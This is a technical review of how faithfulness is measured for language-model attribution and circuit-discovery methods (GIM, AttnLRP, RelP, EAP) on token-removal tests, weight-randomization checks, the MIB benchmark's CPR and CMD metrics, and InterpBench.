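Dividing by *f*(*x*) can make the relative drop misleading if the output is a logit, as in the GIM paper's example target for token attributions. Adding the same constant to every logit changes the relative drop but not the model's prediction. The logit of "no" can also fall because the prompt no longer looks like a question, even if "no" keeps its lead over "yes".

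### GIM's results

Edin and colleagues tested seven instruction-tuned models: Gemma-2 2B and 9B, Llama-3.2 1B and 3B, Llama-3.1 8B, and Qwen-2.5 1.5B and 3B. They used 199 to 300 prompts from each of six datasets: BoolQ, FEVER, SciFact, HateXplain, movie reviews and Twitter posts labelled by sentiment. They compared GIM with gradient times input, integrated gradients (IG), DeepLIFT and AttnLRP. These are some of the comprehensiveness scores, with standard deviations in brackets:

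| Dataset and model | Gradient times input | IG | DeepLIFT | AttnLRP | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, Llama-3.2 1B | 0.18 (0.07) | 0.20 (0.09) | 0.26 (0.09) | 0.66 (0.03) | 0.69 (0.03) |
| Twitter, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.45 (0.05) | 0.55 (0.05) | 0.54 (0.05) | 0.68 (0.02) | 0.69 (0.02) |
| FEVER, Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.43 (0.21) | 0.03 (0.09) | 0.31 (0.10) | 0.61 (0.04) | 0.51 (0.03) |
| SciFact, Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.57 (0.20) | 0.65 (0.19) | 0.62 (0.22) | 0.74 (0.10) | 0.74 (0.06) |
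| FEVER, Gemma-2 2B | 0.03 (0.19) | 0.47 (0.10) | 0.12 (0.19) | Not run | 0.42 (0.11) |

GIM's lead over the older methods is usually large. On BoolQ with Llama-3.2 1B, GIM beats IG by 0.49, more than five times the larger of their standard deviations. The exception is Gemma-2 2B, where IG averages 0.55 over the six datasets and GIM averages 0.56, although GIM has better sufficiency.

The comparison with AttnLRP is much closer. Edin and colleagues compared the two methods 30 times, on five models and six datasets. GIM has higher comprehensiveness in 17 comparisons, AttnLRP in 9, and they tie in 4. GIM's average advantage is only about 0.005. The gap is larger than both standard deviations in only three comparisons, and AttnLRP scores higher in two of those, including by 0.10 on FEVER with Qwen-2.5 1.5B. GIM does better on sufficiency, with 21 wins, 5 losses and an average advantage of 0.03.

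A gap smaller than a standard deviation is small compared with the usual variation in individual scores, but it may still be real, because an average over hundreds of prompts can be much more precise than those scores. Overall, GIM is at least as good as AttnLRP on these tests, and its clearest improvement is in finding a set of tokens that is enough to produce the answer.

AttnLRP had no implementation for Gemma, so GIM was compared only with the older methods on two of the seven models. The test also includes FEVER and HateXplain, the two datasets used to choose the temperature. This overlap probably matters little because the results barely changed with temperature, but the other four datasets provide a more independent test.

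On BoolQ with Llama-3.2 1B, gradient times input scored 0.18 for comprehensiveness and 0.71 for sufficiency. Flipping the sign of every attribution would reverse the ranking and swap these two scores, because the most-relevant-first order would become the least-relevant-first order and vice versa. The resulting scores of 0.71 and 0.18 would be slightly better than GIM's 0.69 and 0.22.

Gradient times input had lower comprehensiveness than sufficiency in 38 of the 42 combinations of model and dataset. Ranking tokens at random would not produce this pattern, so gradient times input seems to find important tokens but often give them the wrong sign. With its signs flipped, it would have beaten GIM on both scores in 10 combinations and lost on both in 18, so part of GIM's lead comes from getting the sign right.

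Normalization may be the cause. Gradient times input estimates the effect of scaling up a token's embedding. The first RMSNorm removes the change in scale before the first attention block, so that block's output stays the same. But the scaled-up embedding remains in the residual stream, so the first block's output makes up a smaller share of the input to later layers. Scaling up an important token could therefore lower the target. Removing normalization freeze from GIM often brings the reversal back, which fits this explanation, although removing the halving rule has a similar effect.

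The results also confirm that the tokens interact. In an additive model, comprehensiveness and sufficiency would add up to the same total for every attribution method. On BoolQ with Llama-3.2 1B, they add up to 0.91 for GIM and 0.63 for IG.

### Inputs the model has never seen

Halfway through the removal curve for a BoolQ prompt of average length, we have replaced nearly 600 tokens with spaces. The model's output may fall because we removed the evidence, or because the input no longer resembles its training data. We replace the same number of tokens for every method at each step, so the unfamiliar input doesn't automatically favour one method. But it could favour methods that rank formatting or instructions highest, because removing those may disrupt the model more than removing the evidence would.

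*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that the scores can depend heavily on how a model handles unfamiliar inputs. It adds a detector for inputs with tokens removed and changes the model's output only on those inputs. On BoolQ, this raised the comprehensiveness of gradient attributions from 0.03 to 0.73, while F1 on ordinary inputs stayed at 58.4. With the detector, even random attributions reached 0.65. Llama presumably contains no such detector, but the example shows that a model's behaviour on damaged text can be almost independent of its behaviour on normal text.

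One remedy is to train a new model on the damaged inputs. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposed this test for image classifiers under the name ROAR, for remove and retrain:

1. Compute attributions for every training and test image.
2. Remove a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels from each image.
3. Train a new model on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A lower accuracy counts as a better attribution.

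The new model was trained on damaged images, so a drop in accuracy suggests that useful information is gone. However, ROAR tests this new model instead of the one we wanted to explain. If two features are fully redundant and the original model uses only one, the new model can learn to use the other. The ROAR paper notes that accuracy might not fall until all the redundant features are gone. Retraining for each method and each share of removed tokens would also take far too much compute for most language models.

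*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) describes an example in which the wrong attribution gets the better ROAR score. An input consists of two random bits, and the correct label is the first bit. Some models rely on the first bit and others on the second. For models that rely on the second bit, an accurate attribution method would remove that bit, and a new model could still predict the label from the first. A rule that always removes the first bit, regardless of the model, would leave a new model with no information about the label, and so would get the better ROAR score.

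They found the same problem on real images. Blurring an attribution map can't add information about the model, but it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. The shape of the removed area probably explains this. On photographs of birds, a retrained model had 71% accuracy after removing a random half of the pixels, but 28% after removing a random rectangle of the same area. Attributions that select connected regions therefore score better under ROAR. The experiments used only images, but something similar may happen with text, since removing a whole phrase destroys more information than removing the same number of scattered words.

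One can also train the model on incomplete inputs before explaining it. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) calls this Counterfactual Training. It argues that on unfamiliar inputs, an explanation partly reflects the random seed and the assumptions built into the model, rather than what the model learned from data. Counterfactual Training reduces this influence but may not remove it completely.

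*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) applied the idea to models that already have a mask token, by fine-tuning them on a mixture of complete and masked texts. After ordinary fine-tuning, models given only mask tokens did worse than always guessing the most common class. A model with no information should at least match that guess, so this is good evidence that fully masked text was unfamiliar to them. After masked fine-tuning, the models matched the guess without losing accuracy on complete texts.

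Madsen and colleagues moved masking into pretraining with Steerling-8B. Each training step picks a noise level *t* between 0 and 1, masks each token with probability *t*, and trains the model to recover the missing tokens. The training text therefore ranges from intact to fully masked, as it does along a removal curve. This makes removal tests more trustworthy for Steerling-8B, but it doesn't help with models that are already trained, such as the seven in the GIM experiments. Fine-tuning one of those on masked text would make the test more valid, but the result would describe the fine-tuned model, which is somewhat different from the original.

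### Attainable scores differ between models

Even a perfect attribution doesn't score 1 for comprehensiveness and 0 for sufficiency. The attributions for the four-token review were exact, yet they scored 0.75 and 0.50. The review has the same contributions, in a different order, as a toy model that Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) use in *Normalized AOPC*. In all their toy models, the input is (1, 1, 1, 1), the baseline is zero and the full output is 1. They searched all orderings for the lowest and highest possible average drop:

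| Toy model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄ | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄ | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.7(x₁ OR x₂) + 0.3(x₃ OR x₄) | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| 0.7(x₁ AND x₂) + 0.3(x₃ AND x₄) | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The highest value is the best possible comprehensiveness, and the lowest is the best possible sufficiency. The second model has better limits than the first only because it relies mostly on one input. A comprehensiveness of 0.60 would be the best possible score for the OR model but is below the worst possible score for the AND model.

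When inputs are redundant, one ranking can't be best on both tests. The OR model gets its highest comprehensiveness from the ranking *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, *x*₄, which puts redundant inputs next to each other, so removing the first two lowers the output by 0.7. It gets its best sufficiency from a ranking such as *x*₁, *x*₃, *x*₄, *x*₂, whose first two inputs are enough for the full output. But that ranking has the lowest possible comprehensiveness, 0.325, because removing those two inputs leaves a backup for each. If a prompt states twice that the kettle is blue, ranking both statements at the top therefore gives better comprehensiveness, while ranking one at the top and the other near the bottom gives better sufficiency.

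Normalized AOPC rescales each score to the range that is possible for that model and input:

normalized score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Trying all *N*! orderings is feasible only for very short texts. For longer ones, the researchers use beam search, which builds an ordering one token at a time and keeps only the *B* best partial orderings at each step. This takes about *BN*² forward passes.

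They tested the method on twelve small language models fine-tuned for classification. On short Yelp reviews, the highest attainable comprehensiveness averaged about 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Normalization often changed which model appeared to have the most faithful explanations. On news articles, the rank correlation between the models' comprehensiveness before and after normalization was only 0.25. The ranking of attribution methods within a model changed much less, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.99.

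Comparing GIM with AttnLRP on the same model is therefore probably safe without normalization. But GIM scores 0.72 on BoolQ with Llama-3.2 3B and 0.43 with Gemma-2 9B, and this difference doesn't show that it explains Llama better. Dividing by *f*(*x*) doesn't make scores comparable across models, since all the toy models already have an output of 1.

Normalizing GIM's results would also take a lot of compute. With a beam of 5, a BoolQ prompt of average length would need about 7 million forward passes. Models trained on the news dataset needed a beam of 1,000 before the limits became stable. The researchers suspect that a large beam is needed when several words have to be removed together before the output changes, but they haven't tested this.

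### Methods that keep different amounts of text

Removal curves use only the ranking, and each step removes a token completely. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) instead lets the size of each attribution determine how likely the token is to survive. Huang and Chan examined a version of this test for models that generate text. Each token has an attribution *s_i* between 0 and 1. The test keeps the token's embedding with probability *s_i* and sets it to zero otherwise, then measures how far the distribution over the next token moves. For the companion test, it keeps each token with probability 1 − *s_i*, which tends to remove the important ones. The two scores are

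Soft-NS = max(0, D_zero − D_keep) / D_zero
Soft-NC = D_remove / D_zero

*D* is the Hellinger distance between the original and new distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no token in common. *D_zero* is the distance when all embeddings are zero. Soft-NS corresponds to sufficiency and Soft-NC to comprehensiveness, but higher is better for both.

A method can improve its Soft-NS by giving every token a high attribution, because the test then keeps more of the text. With Llama on movie reviews, Huang and Chan found that DeepLIFT, IG and gradient times input kept about 18 to 20 words on average. Random attributions kept 80 words and scored 0.132, well above DeepLIFT's 0.087. Their own method, Grad-ELLM, scored best with 0.138, but it kept 62 words.

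They fix this by raising all attributions to a power α, chosen so that the average attribution equals a target π. Suppose a method assigns 0.81, 0.09, 0.01 and 0.09 to four tokens. The test then keeps one token on average, or 25%. If the target is 40%, α = 1/2 changes the attributions to 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3 without changing their ranking, and the test keeps 1.6 tokens on average. The test repeats this for targets from 5% to 95% and reports the area under the resulting curve as π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC.

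With this correction, random attributions no longer look good at keeping information. On Llama, they average 0.427 on π-Soft-NS over five datasets, lower than every other method. DeepLIFT scores highest at 0.505, followed by gradient times input and IG at 0.504. Grad-ELLM gets 0.487.

Grad-ELLM has the best average on π-Soft-NC, 0.919 compared with 0.887 for DeepLIFT, but most of this lead comes from BoolQ. Scores on BoolQ exceed 1 because removing important tokens changed the output more than setting all embeddings to zero did. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM averages 0.55, about the same as DeepLIFT and slightly less than plain attention weights, which average 0.57. On Mistral, Grad-ELLM averages 0.520 across all five datasets, compared with 0.517 for DeepLIFT and 0.499 for random attributions. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, random attributions score better on π-Soft-NC than DeepLIFT,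 IG and gradient times input.

Huang and Chan also report that the methods beat random attributions only when the test keeps or removes more than about half of the text. They can't tell whether the models need a lot of context to do the tasks or the methods put their top-ranked tokens in the wrong order. The test itself may also explain the small gaps. When Huang and Chan restored tokens to Llama in ranked order instead of at random, the methods differed from random attributions much more clearly. The area under the error-rate curve averaged 0.142 for DeepLIFT and 0.213 for random attributions, where lower is better.

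A second version of the test stores the attention weights from the original prompt and reuses them on the altered one. This prevents attention self-repair, but it leaves out any effect a token has by changing where heads attend. Reusing the weights also changes the ranking of methods. On Llama, Grad-ELLM no longer leads, with an average π-Soft-NC of 0.500 compared with 0.532 for Value Zeroing, which sets each token's representation to zero in turn.

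The correction addresses only the amount of text. The test still sets embeddings to zero, so its inputs resemble the model's training data no more than text full of spaces does. Huang and Chan list this as a limitation.

### Randomizing the weights

A method could do well on removal tests without using the model's weights. If predictions for most movie reviews depend on words like "wonderful", a fixed list of emotional words would produce a good ranking. Randomizing the weights and recomputing the attributions would reveal this, because the attributions would stay the same. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced this test in two versions. One randomizes more and more layers until none of the trained weights remain, and the other randomizes a single layer at a time. A companion test trains a model on shuffled labels and checks whether its attributions differ from those of a model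 trained on the true labels.

The two tests exposed serious problems in some image methods. The best-known failure is guided backpropagation, which blocks negative gradients in the backward pass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* stresses that passing is necessary but not sufficient, since an attribution can depend on the weights and still be wrong. For example, a gradient with random noise added still depends on the weights, but it changes with every run.

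*Double Trouble* (2021) applied the test to input marginalization, a method for text models that replaces each word with alternatives that BERT considers likely and measures the change in a classifier's output. The attributions changed too little when the researchers randomized the classifier's last layer. On three datasets, BERT guessed the missing word correctly about half to two-thirds of the time, so the replacement is often the original word. The output then doesn't change, and the word gets a low attribution whatever the classifier does.

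GIM modifies the backward pass, so results for other methods that do this are relevant to it. *Playing the network backward* (2026) randomized all the layers of two image networks and compared the absolute values of the attributions before and after. On VGG-16, LRP with the ε-rule had a rank correlation of 0.34, the highest of the methods tested. On ResNet-50, two LRP rules had correlations of about 0.25, close to IG's. These networks have no attention, so the numbers don't transfer directly to GIM, but they are a reason to run the same check on it.

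The result of a randomization test can depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested a vision transformer with built-in explanations and compared the explanations before and after randomization. Their cosine similarity was 0.96, which by itself would look like a clear failure, but their rank correlation was negative and the overlap between their top 10% of image patches was 11%, about what chance would produce. Cosine similarity was high because all the attributions were positive and varied smoothly. For token attributions, it therefore makes sense to compare rankings and top tokens as well as the raw numbers.

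The result of this test also depends on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) built images that contain several objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided backpropagation is known for failing the test, but it passed on these images, highlighting the relevant object for the trained model and producing visibly different maps for a random one. When an image contains only one object, a method that highlights the object will produce similar maps for almost any model. A prompt with one obvious sentiment word has the same weakness. A better prompt for testing GIM would contain several plausible candidates. For example, it could give the colours of a kettle, a cup and a plate, then ask about one of them.

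## Testing attributions to internal components

Removing a token changes every component that reads it, so token tests are weak evidence about the score of a particular head or edge. To test those scores, we have to change the components themselves.

### Agreement with activation patching

Attribution patching estimates the results of activation patching, so the most direct test is to run both and compare them. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did this for RelP, their version of attribution patching that uses LRP rules.

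They used the Mary-and-John task, which researchers call indirect object identification (IOI) because the missing name, Mary, is the indirect object, the person who receives the apple. The right answer is always the name that appears only once. Even small models do this well, which is one reason the task is popular.

The researchers wrote 100 prompts from three templates and paired each with a counterfactual in which the two names trade roles, so "John" becomes the right answer. The target score was the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the counterfactual answer. They then measured the Pearson correlation between the estimated effects and those from activation patching. In each cell below, the first number is for attribution patching and the second is for RelP:

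| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.67, 0.88 | 0.96, 0.98 | 0.55, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73, 0.90 | 0.98, 0.99 | 0.51, 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70, 0.87 | 0.88, 0.90 | 0.50, 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68, 0.92 | 0.93, 0.97 | 0.72, 0.98 |
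| Qwen2-7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |

RelP has a higher correlation than attribution patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The largest gain is for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, from 0.006 to 0.956. For attention outputs, attribution patching is usually good already, and in GPT-2 Small it is slightly better than RelP.

Only the normalization freeze and the identity rule at activation functions can explain the gains in GPT-2 and Pythia. RelP also has a rule that holds attention weights constant, but the researchers didn't use it in these experiments, and they used halving only for Qwen and Gemma, which have gated MLPs. The normalization freeze suits this test well because the two prompts are so similar. GIM also freezes normalization but has no identity rule, so these results support only part of GIM.

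RelP did worst on Qwen2-7B, the largest model, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.62. It is unclear whether the model's size is responsible. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so this test can't detect uniform double-counting. If every estimate were twice the true effect, the correlation would still be 1.

Edin and colleagues report no such comparison for GIM. Activation patching changes one component at a time, while GIM is meant to estimate what happens when several change together, so a low correlation between the two wouldn't necessarily count against GIM.

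Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also compared RelP with integrated gradients (IG) on the features of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features. They used autoencoders that Marks and colleagues had trained for Pythia-70M, and tested whether the model made verbs agree with their subjects. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They scored the features on 300 prompts and kept those above a threshold. They then replaced the other features with their averages and measured how much of the preference remained on 100 new prompts.

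RelP's circuits preserved about as much of the preference as those from IG, which needed ten integration steps. RelP did somewhat better than IG when the circuits consisted of neurons instead of features. With either method, about 100 features accounted for most of the behaviour, while accounting for half of it took roughly 1,500 neurons. These figures leave out the first third of each circuit because early components mostly process particular words, which may not occur in the test prompts.

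### Circuit performance on MIB

A circuit's performance depends on how its parts work together, so accurate scores for single components don't guarantee a good circuit. *MIB* therefore tests whole circuits. It keeps the top-ranked edges, replaces the activations on all other edges with those from a counterfactual prompt, and measures how well the model still does the task.

| Task | Example | Models |
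|---|---|---|
| IOI | "John gave an apple to" | GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B |
| Arithmetic | "What is the sum of 13 and 25?" | Llama-3.1 8B |
| Multiple choice | "A box is brown. What color is a box?" | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B |
| ARC Easy | School science question with four options | Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B |
| ARC Challenge | Harder question of the same kind | Llama-3.1 8B |

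The benchmark uses only the eleven combinations on which the model has at least 75% accuracy. Each prompt has a fixed counterfactual with a different correct answer, so all methods are tested with the same replacement activations.

Let *m* be the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the answer that would be correct for the counterfactual. The benchmark defines the faithfulness of a circuit *C* as

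f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where *N* is the full model and ∅ is the empty circuit, in which every edge has its counterfactual activation. An empty circuit scores 0 and the full model scores 1. But *f* can also exceed 1, and a circuit with *f* = 2 is not more faithful than one with *f* = 1 in the sense of matching what the model computes.

To see how a circuit can outscore the full model, suppose that some parts of the model add 5 to *m* on the original prompt and others, like the negative name movers in GPT-2, subtract 2. On the counterfactual prompt the correct answer is the other name, so both contributions change sign. If the contributions simply add up, we get:

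| Circuit | Supporting parts | Opposing parts | m | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | −5 | +2 | −3 | 0 |
| Supporting parts only | +5 | +2 | 7 | 1.67 |
| Opposing parts only | −5 | −2 | −7 | −0.67 |
| Full model | +5 | −2 | 3 | 1 |

In the second row, the opposing parts are outside the circuit and have their counterfactual activations, so they push against "John" instead of "Mary". Leaving them out of the circuit therefore removes their opposition to the original answer and also helps the model give that answer.

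### CPR and CMD

The benchmark measures *f* for circuits that contain 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100% of the edges. It summarizes the resulting curve in two ways. With *C_k* for the circuit that contains a share *k* of the edges, the circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the circuit-model distance (CMD) are

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk
CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

CPR is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. The trapezoidal rule approximates both areas by joining the measured points with straight lines.

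Here are two short curves as an example:

| Share of edges | f, curve A | f, curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

For curve A, CPR is 0.2 · 0.5 + 0.3 · 1.3 + 0.5 · 1.3 = 1.14, where each term is the width of an interval times the average height over it. The average distances from 1 over the same intervals are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3, so CMD is 0.10 + 0.09 + 0.15 = 0.34. Curve B has a CPR of 0.90 and a CMD of 0.10. A has the better CPR, but B has the better CMD because its circuits match the full model from 20% of the edges onwards.

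For any single curve,

CPR + CMD = 1 + 2 · (area of the curve above 1)

If the curve never rises above 1, the two metrics therefore contain the same information. When CPR is above 1, CMD is at least CPR − 1.

Both metrics give most of their weight to large circuits. Under the trapezoidal rule, the circuit with half of the edges has a weight of 0.4, and the one with a fifth of the edges has a weight of 0.2. The circuits with at most 5% of the edges have a combined weight of about 0.07, although these are the ones a researcher could hope to study by hand. The full model always contributes 0.25 to CPR, which is nearly all of the 0.27 average for random rankings.

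### GIM's results on MIB

Edin and colleagues ran EAP with GIM's modified backward pass on all eleven combinations and compared the results with the benchmark's published scores. EAP-IG-inputs, which averages the gradient over blends of the two prompts, was the best of the older methods that had scores for every combination.

| Task and model | CPR: EAP | CPR: EAP-IG-inputs | CPR: GIM | CMD: EAP | CMD: EAP-IG-inputs | CMD: GIM |
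|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 | 1.20 | 1.85 | 2.24 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 0.26 | 1.63 | 2.02 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 | 1.29 | 3.20 | 3.54 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| IOI, Llama-3.1 | 0.85 | 2.08 | 2.54 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 1.09 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 2.47 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
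| Multiple choice, Gemma-2 | 1.49 | 1.64 | 2.52 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.65 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| ARC Easy, Gemma-2 | 1.08 | 1.53 | 2.36 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| ARC Easy, Llama-3.1 | 0.80 | 1.04 | 1.39 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| ARC Challenge, Llama-3.1 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1.65 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Average | 0.93 | 1.56 | 2.13 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

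On CPR, GIM beats EAP-IG-inputs in every row of the table while using a single backward pass, and this consistency is more convincing than the size of any one gain. Edin and colleagues write that the gains are especially large on arithmetic and ARC, but arithmetic has the smallest gain, 0.10. The largest, 1.31, is on multiple choice with Qwen-2.5. Its size is uncertain because that task has only 50 test prompts and the paper gives no error bars for the circuit scores.

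GIM is not the best method in every row. Activation patching of each edge scored 2.30 on IOI with GPT-2, slightly more than GIM's 2.24. The comparison also leaves out methods that score whole components. In the results of Arad and colleagues, two of these scored 1.69 and 1.87 on multiple choice with Llama-3.1, compared with 1.65 for GIM.

On CMD, GIM's advantage disappears. It does better than EAP-IG-inputs in three rows, worse in four, and ties in four. Plain EAP is about as good as GIM, and the gap between their averages (0.08 for EAP and 0.07 for GIM) is mostly due to rounding.

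The benchmark builds different circuits for CPR and CMD, which is why it can report a CPR of 2.13 alongside a CMD of 0.07. If both scores described the same circuits, a CPR that high would force CMD to be at least 1.13. The benchmark ranks edges by their signed scores for CPR, so a good method puts opposing edges last, but it ranks them by absolute value for CMD, so the signs don't matter. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM leads on CPR because it is better at telling supporting components from opposing ones. The token tests are consistent with this, since part of GIM's lead over gradient times input there came from getting the signs right.

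### The dispute over CMD

Edin and colleagues consider CMD flawed because it penalizes a method for correctly giving an opposing component a large negative score. Ranking components by absolute value puts that component in the circuit early, which lowers *f* and raises CMD.

The example with supporting and opposing parts shows when this happens. Suppose there are fewer opposing edges than supporting ones, but each has a larger effect than any supporting edge. A correct ranking by absolute value adds the opposing edges first, and *f* falls to −0.67 before rising to 1. But if the supporting edges have the larger effects, *f* first rises to 1.67 and then falls to 1 as the opposing edges are added. A method that missed the opposing edges would leave them until the end, so *f* would stay near 1.67 for longer and the method's CMD would be worse. Finding opposing components can therefore also improve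 a method's CMD.

CMD is also closer to what we usually want from an explanation. If a model contains parts that work against the right answer, a circuit without them describes a different model that does the task better. A method could get an excellent CPR by finding the subnetwork that does the task best, even if the full model works differently. Arad and colleagues recommend CPR for finding circuits that perform a task well, and CMD for explaining the whole algorithm, including unwanted behaviour.

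CMD, as the benchmark computes it, gives no credit for correct signs, while CPR rewards a circuit for going far beyond the model's own behaviour. CPR averages also favour tasks with a lot of internal opposition, because *f* can rise much further above 1 there. The results support GIM for separating components that help from those that hurt, but give little reason to prefer it for deciding which components matter at all.

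### Shared task and newer entries

*MIB* has a public test set, which researchers can download to develop their methods, and a private one, which is meant to measure the state of the art. Researchers have to upload their circuits to have them evaluated on the private set. For IOI, the private set contains names and objects that don't occur in the public data. Edin and colleagues based their claim of state-of-the-art results on the public set, not the private one.

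This matters for comparing GIM with the entries to the BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, a competition based on the benchmark. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined several methods in three ways. Their parallel ensemble averages the scores of EAP and both versions of EAP-IG. The sequential ensemble starts from EAP-IG-inputs and then trains a mask that decides which edges to keep, using 1,000 training steps. The hybrid averages all four sets of scores. They published results on both test sets, which allows a fair comparison of CPR with GIM on the public one:

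| Method | Test set | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs | Public | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 | 1.55 |
| Hybrid ensemble | Public | 2.23 | 1.83 | 1.22 | 1.76 |
| GIM | Public | 2.24 | 2.02 | 2.47 | 2.24 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | Private | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 | 1.59 |
| Hybrid ensemble | Private | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 1.83 |

GIM and the hybrid are nearly equal on GPT-2, and GIM leads on Qwen-2.5, mostly because of the multiple-choice task. On CMD, the hybrid averages 0.03 over these combinations and GIM about 0.05. Mondorf and colleagues advise caution about their public scores because they couldn't exactly reproduce the benchmark's baselines.

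Published tables sometimes mix the two test sets. Arad and colleagues label their results as private, but their numbers for EAP-IG-inputs are public, so the ensembles' lead over that baseline compares scores from different test sets. The GIM paper lists the hybrid's private score of 1.88 on IOI with Qwen-2.5 next to its own public results. Public and private scores differ only slightly, but some methods' leads are also small.

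Another entry to the shared task improved how edges are selected after scoring. It resampled the training prompts, recomputed the scores, and discarded edges whose scores kept changing sign. It also reserved a fixed share of the circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores and chose the rest by absolute value. Arad and colleagues report especially good CMD results for this entry, and suggest that discarding unstable edges makes a circuit behave more like the whole model. These steps work on any set of signed scores, so they could also be combined with GIM.

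The leaderboard stayed open after the competition, and researchers still use the benchmark. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) compared RelP with the methods in the original benchmark, and RelP had the best CMD on three of the five Llama-3.1 tasks and the second-best on the other two. LRP rules without GIM's softmax change can therefore do very well on CMD. Comparing RelP and GIM on both metrics would help show what the softmax change adds, especially since the published ablations of GIM cover only attributions to tokens.

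### Models with known circuits

Both metrics measure how a circuit performs, but neither can tell us whether it contains the right edges. To check that, we need a model whose circuit we already know. *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers of this kind, nearly all made in three steps:

1. Write a short program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer.
2. Compile the program into transformer weights with a tool called Tracr. Each step of the program now has a known place in the model.
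3. Train a new transformer to carry out the same computation in the same components, but with weights more like those of an ordinary model.

The usual measure of success is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a random edge from the true circuit scores higher than a random edge outside it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard et al., 2026) reran several methods on 15 of these models and one new model built the same way. The study excluded near-duplicates, which make up more than half of the original collection. One method was ACDC, the slower search that removes edges one by one and checks each removal by patching.

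| Measure | EAP | EAP-IG | ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median AUROC | 0.960 | 0.975 | 0.979 |
| Mean AUROC | 0.896 | 0.949 | 0.956 |
| Median precision, circuit no larger than the true one | 0.600 | 0.583 | 0.708 |
| Median recall, circuit no larger than the true one | 0.586 | 0.583 | 0.562 |
| Mean CPR | 0.831 | 0.945 | 0.956 |
| Mean CMD | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.043 |

Precision is the share of selected edges that belong to the true circuit, and recall is the share of the true circuit that the method selected. EAP-IG had an AUROC of 0.975 but found only about 58% of the true circuit's edges when it could select no more edges than the circuit has. This can happen because true circuits are small, with a median of 5.7% of the model's edges. In a model with 262 edges, that would be about 15 edges. With an AUROC of 0.975, about 2.5% of the other 247 edges, or six, would outrank the average true edge,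 which is a lot for a circuit of 15.

The means differ much more than the medians, so EAP-IG improved on EAP mainly in the cases where EAP did badly. Earlier InterpBench results from Arad and colleagues look quite different, with AUROCs of 0.73 for EAP, 0.71 for EAP-IG-inputs and 0.81 for EAP-IG-activations. The numbers are not directly comparable because the two evaluations used different models, implementations and ways of computing AUROC.

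CPR and CMD add up to 0.999 for every method that Tan and colleagues tested. Circuit sizes range from 0.001 to 1, a width of 0.999, so by the formula above hardly any circuit outscored its full model. These models therefore seem to contain few parts that oppose the task, unlike the language models in *MIB*.

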